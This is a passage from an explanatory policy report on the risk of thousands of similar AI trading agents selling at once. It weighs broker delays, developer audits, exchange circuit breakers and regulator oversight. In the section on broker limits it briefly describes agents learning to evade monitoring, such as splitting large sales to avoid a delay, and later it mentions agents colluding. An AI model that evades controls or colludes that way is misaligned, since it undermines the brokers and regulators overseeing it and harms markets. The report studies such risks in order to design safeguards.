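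Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*). Such limits would help protect a user from an agent that deletes her e-mails or empties her account. They would do less to prevent harm from the combined actions of 30,000 similar agents that each stay within their limits.

### Why platforms should control the timing

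The broker is the best place for the first safeguard against a rush because it can see all its customers' orders as they arrive. If it built the agents, it also knows which model, add-ons and schedule each one uses. It can change a default for everyone overnight and slow down a crowded trade without asking 30,000 people to do anything.

The delay should ideally come before the agent makes its decision. American brokers generally must make every effort to execute a customer's order promptly, so holding back a finished order could create legal trouble. If the broker varies when each agent starts and reads the news, no order is held back. An agent that starts at 11:40 would also see the company's denial. The broker can easily do this with an agent inside its own app, but an outside agent makes its decision elsewhere, and the broker sees only the order.

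The broker could limit the combined sales of outside agents, for example by letting them sell up to $128,000 of the stock per minute, which is normal volume, and holding the rest. Customers would have to agree to this when they connect an agent. The broker should choose among waiting orders at random, because first come, first served would reward people with faster software and encourage everyone to hurry, much as Chile's cap did.

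The limit should be built into the broker's systems as well as the agent's instructions. Reed and colleagues warn that training may encourage agents to evade monitoring that interferes with their goals. An agent that learns that large sales are delayed might split them into smaller ones. A cap on agents' combined sales of a stock would be harder to avoid.

Delaying sales carries a risk that delaying car charging doesn't, because other traders might notice the first few thousand sales, guess that more are coming, and sell ahead of them. This happened in Chile, where savers waited four days and anyone could read the adviser's e-mail. A two-hour delay gives other traders less time, and they would have to guess how many agents were still waiting.

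The broker doesn't want angry customers or another margin crisis like the one in January 2021, but it usually earns more when people trade more. A broker that slows agents down could also lose customers to one that doesn't. Reed and colleagues note that careful monitoring can increase a firm's legal risk, because it produces evidence that the firm knew about a problem. Brokers are therefore unlikely to adopt these safeguards on their own. A rule that applies to all of them would remove much of the disadvantage of doing so.

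Each broker also sees only its own customers' orders. If the 150,000 agents are divided equally among five brokers, each broker sees $3 million of sales in five minutes. That is nearly five times the stock's normal volume, so all five should notice. If the agents are divided among 100 brokers, each broker sees 300 orders worth $150,000 in total, only about a quarter of normal volume, and has little reason to intervene.

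### What model developers can test

A developer can test how its model behaves before anyone uses it to trade. Most tests check whether one copy of a model gives good answers, but Ross and colleagues argue that we also need "population-level correlation audits", which would measure how similarly many agents behave.

A developer could repeat the comparison of several models with a few hundred situations instead of 64. It could then put copies of the model into a simulated market with false news, a sudden fall or very few buyers, to see whether the copies make these problems worse.

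An audit would be more useful if it reported the situations in which agents tend to be wrong together, rather than a single score for agreement, because agreement is good when the agents are right. If an audit found that a model nearly always sells after an anonymous report of fraud, a broker could ask for a second source before its agents act on such a report. A developer could run much of the audit alone, but comparisons with rivals' models would probably need an independent laboratory or a regulator.

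Model updates need similar care. Aldridge and Krawciw point out that when a supplier upgrades a model, a trading strategy built on it can change without setting off any of the trading firm's alarms, since no single component is broken. A developer could release an update to 1% of agents, then 10%, and then everyone. At each stage, brokers would compare what agents on the old and new versions buy. The developer can't make this comparison alone, because it usually doesn't know what happens after the model answers.

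Ross and colleagues also suggest training models to behave more differently from one another, or slightly varying what each agent sees. The second idea would be easy to try with lists. If a platform shuffles the order for each agent, agents that tend to pick the first item will no longer all choose the same product or stock. Shuffling would not help if all the agents misread the same news story.

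Developers have little commercial reason to make their agents less alike. Customers want the best model, and so does every company that builds a product on one. Ross and colleagues call this a collective action problem, since each choice makes sense on its own but everyone might be better off with more variety. Nagaraj and Lee find a similar problem in a mathematical model of cyber attacks, where firms that can infect one another spend too little on prevention because others receive part of the benefit.

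### Is variety worth a worse model?

Making agents more varied would require some people to use a weaker model. Suppose the best model misreads 5% of company reports and another misreads 8%. If everyone uses the best one, all the agents are wrong 5% of the time. If half the agents use each model, and the two models' errors are independent, all the agents are wrong only 0.4% of the time. But 12.2% of the time, exactly half of them are wrong, and the average error rate rises from 5% to 6.5%.

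Let H be the harm when all the agents are wrong and h the harm when half of them are. Variety reduces the total expected harm if

0.05H > 0.004H + 0.122h

or H > 2.65h. In other words, a full-sized rush has to do more than about 2.7 times as much harm as one half its size. That could easily be true in a small company's shares, where a larger rush exhausts the buyers and sets off automatic sales. It probably isn't true for a large company or an index fund, where the market can absorb either. If both models misread 5% of reports, the same calculation gives 2 instead of 2.65, so it's better to mix models of similar quality.

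Variety would help less where the models share errors, and Ross and colleagues are much more doubtful than Nagaraj and Lee that it would help.

Given this disagreement, relying on variety alone would be unwise. A random delay reduces the rush even if every model makes the same mistake. A broker could still avoid making the problem worse by not giving everyone the same free model. For example, it might rotate the free option among models that perform about equally well and let customers choose another.

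### Stopping a mistake at its source

Companies that supply data and add-ons can reach agents on every model, so they could prevent some errors that agents would share even if they ran on different models. A news service could label the false report as unconfirmed, or tell agents that eight alarming posts all come from one account. It could also send a correction to every agent that received the report. In the laboratory market, agents largely believed eight unanimous comments. A label might have made them more skeptical, but nobody tested that.

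These companies know how many agents receive their data, but usually not what the agents do with it. They also have competing incentives. A reputation for accuracy helps them keep subscribers, but traders pay for speed, and a service that waits for a second source will often be slower than its rivals.

Suppliers should send the same news to all agents at once. If they staggered it to spread out a rush, those who received it first could trade at the expense of the rest. It's fairer for the broker to vary when agents act on the news.

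Suppliers of add-ons should have to keep a record of what they sent and when. If a supplier sent 12,500 agents a message calling the same $3 stock a bargain, investigators could use the record to find the cause in an afternoon. Without it, they would have to reconstruct what was sent from thousands of separate conversations. Popular add-ons also deserve closer review than rare ones, because an error in an add-on with 50 users can't affect a market much.

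### Exchanges as a last line of defence

An exchange receives orders from every broker that trades there, and it can stop all trading. Under rules called circuit breakers, US exchanges pause the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day.

A separate system for individual shares blocks trades too far from the average price of the previous five minutes. During most of the day, the limit is 5% for large companies and 10% for most others, with wider limits for very cheap shares. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for at least five minutes.

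In the example, a pause could give the company time to deny the report and people time to notice that the shares were cheap. If the agents still tried to sell afterwards, trading would reopen with an auction that collects orders and sets one price. Thousands of sellers would then no longer be driving the price down as they rushed to sell to a shrinking set of buyers.

There is good evidence that even a short pause can help. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, interacting trading programs helped drive down prices within minutes, and US shares briefly lost nearly $1 trillion in value. Prices in a major futures market began to recover just after an automatic five-second pause in trading there. Those programs were much simpler than today's AI agents, but buyers would need time to respond to either.

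A badly designed trading halt can make a sell-off worse. In January 2016 China introduced one that paused the market after a 5% fall and closed it for the day at 7%. On two of its first four trading days, investors rushed to sell before the halt closed the market, and the authorities then suspended the system. A short pause in one stock gives people less reason to rush, because they know they can trade again soon.

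Circuit breakers are also limited because they respond to price changes regardless of the cause. They act only after a substantial fall, and they stop sensible buyers as well as mistaken sellers. A rush that moves a price by 4% may never trigger one.

The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to block orders before they reach the exchange if they exceed preset credit or capital limits, look wrong in price or size, or appear to be duplicates. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC later fined it $12 million under the rule.

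The rule suits one program that has gone wrong, but it would probably let through 30,000 small orders from different customers. Brokers must also limit their own total exposure, but a customer who sells shares she already owns adds little credit risk. The SEC could extend the rule by requiring brokers to compare the combined orders from all agents in a stock with its normal trading volume. Brokers already check orders before sending them, so this would be easier than building a new system.

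Breeden said in her June speech that the Bank of England's research on trading agents could explore whether markets need something like a kill switch for faulty AI models. Exchanges would find one hard to use with the information they have now. Even India's order tags don't identify the underlying model, so an exchange couldn't stop only the agents making the mistake. If an exchange could identify them, the switch would also stop any useful buying by agents on that model, and owners would need another way to sell. The switch would be worth having for a model that has clearly malfunctioned, but it's too broad a measure for an ordinary difference of opinion about a share.

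### What only a regulator can see

A regulator can combine information that brokers keep from one another. If 100 brokers each had 300 sell orders, only someone with all their records would see that 30,000 agents were making the same trade.

Professional investors had a similar problem in August 2007. Aldridge and Krawciw describe how forced selling by one or more large funds caused losses at many others that used similar strategies, although the funds had no formal connection. Each fund could see its own holdings but not how many other funds owned the same shares. In the paper's simulation, which uses invented data, crowding raised the risk of joint losses from 39.2% to 79.3%.

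Brokers could report how many active agents run on each model, how many trade without approval, and which add-ons are most popular. They could also report how heavily agents' orders in each stock lean toward buying or selling. None of this requires customers' names or conversations. The regulator should probably publish the totals after a delay, because a hedge fund that knew today's figures could run the most popular model itself and trade ahead of everyone using it.

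A monthly report would show in advance that, for example, 80% of agents depend on one model, and regulators could then set limits or ask for a test. It can't stop a five-minute rush, so brokers or exchanges still need fast, automatic protection. Ross and colleagues raise the related idea of requiring companies to disclose which models they use. If orders carried the model's name, an exchange could also see in real time which agents were causing a rush.

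The Bank of England has done more work on this than most. Breeden wrote in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, that the Bank was using simulations to learn when AI agents trade alike and make a crisis worse. The project, called Logos, includes the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks. It could also test whether agents would behave better if their goals included market stability, but it would be hard to persuade people to buy an agent that sometimes puts the market's interests before theirs.

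By November the Bank was more worried. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control groups of interacting agents, and that shared technologies and suppliers were tying financial firms more closely together. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could collude and threaten liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026).

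Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee still considers agent use limited in the most important parts of finance. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 46% of the financial firms that answered in full had agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These are regulated firms with staff to supervise the agents. The survey doesn't cover retail customers who turn off approvals on their phones.

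Most existing proposals concern individual firms. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has published 12 practices for responsible use of AI. According to Business Quarter, these include management oversight, testing and incident handling. A broker could follow all 12 well and still have thousands of agents selling the same stock as other brokers' agents. The Bank's committee says that agents could destabilise markets even when each works as its owner intended.

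Britain also has a regime for "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. Reed and colleagues expect the Treasury to bring major AI companies into it by the end of 2026. The regime would help if a popular model suddenly stopped working. It's less suited to a model that keeps working and gives a million people the same bad answer, because it covers failures and disruptions of service.

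The FCA's plans may be more useful. They would cover agents' identity, the authority users give them, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the regulator is mainly concerned about agents that start moving money or investing "at speed and scale". A reliable record of whose agent placed an order would settle many disputes between one customer and one company. If the record also named the agent's underlying model, the FCA could use it to look for herding.

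Regulators have a duty to protect the whole market, which no broker or developer has, but they can be slow. In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on technology that guides investors, and it withdrew the rule two years later without replacing it. Regulators also have limited reach. An agent on a laptop may use a model from one country to trade through a broker in another, and its owner may not be a regulated firm in either. The broker is still the easiest of these parties to regulate, because the order has to pass through it.

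Outside finance, there may be no exchange that can pause the agents and no regulator that receives their orders. If 20,000 agents try to reserve a puppy, the shelter could put visitors in an online queue, but a small charity may not know how. The companies that supply the agents could do more by limiting how many agents visit one small website at once, and by adding a random wait when a request isn't urgent, since a ten-minute delay in asking about a puppy makes little difference to the agent's owner.
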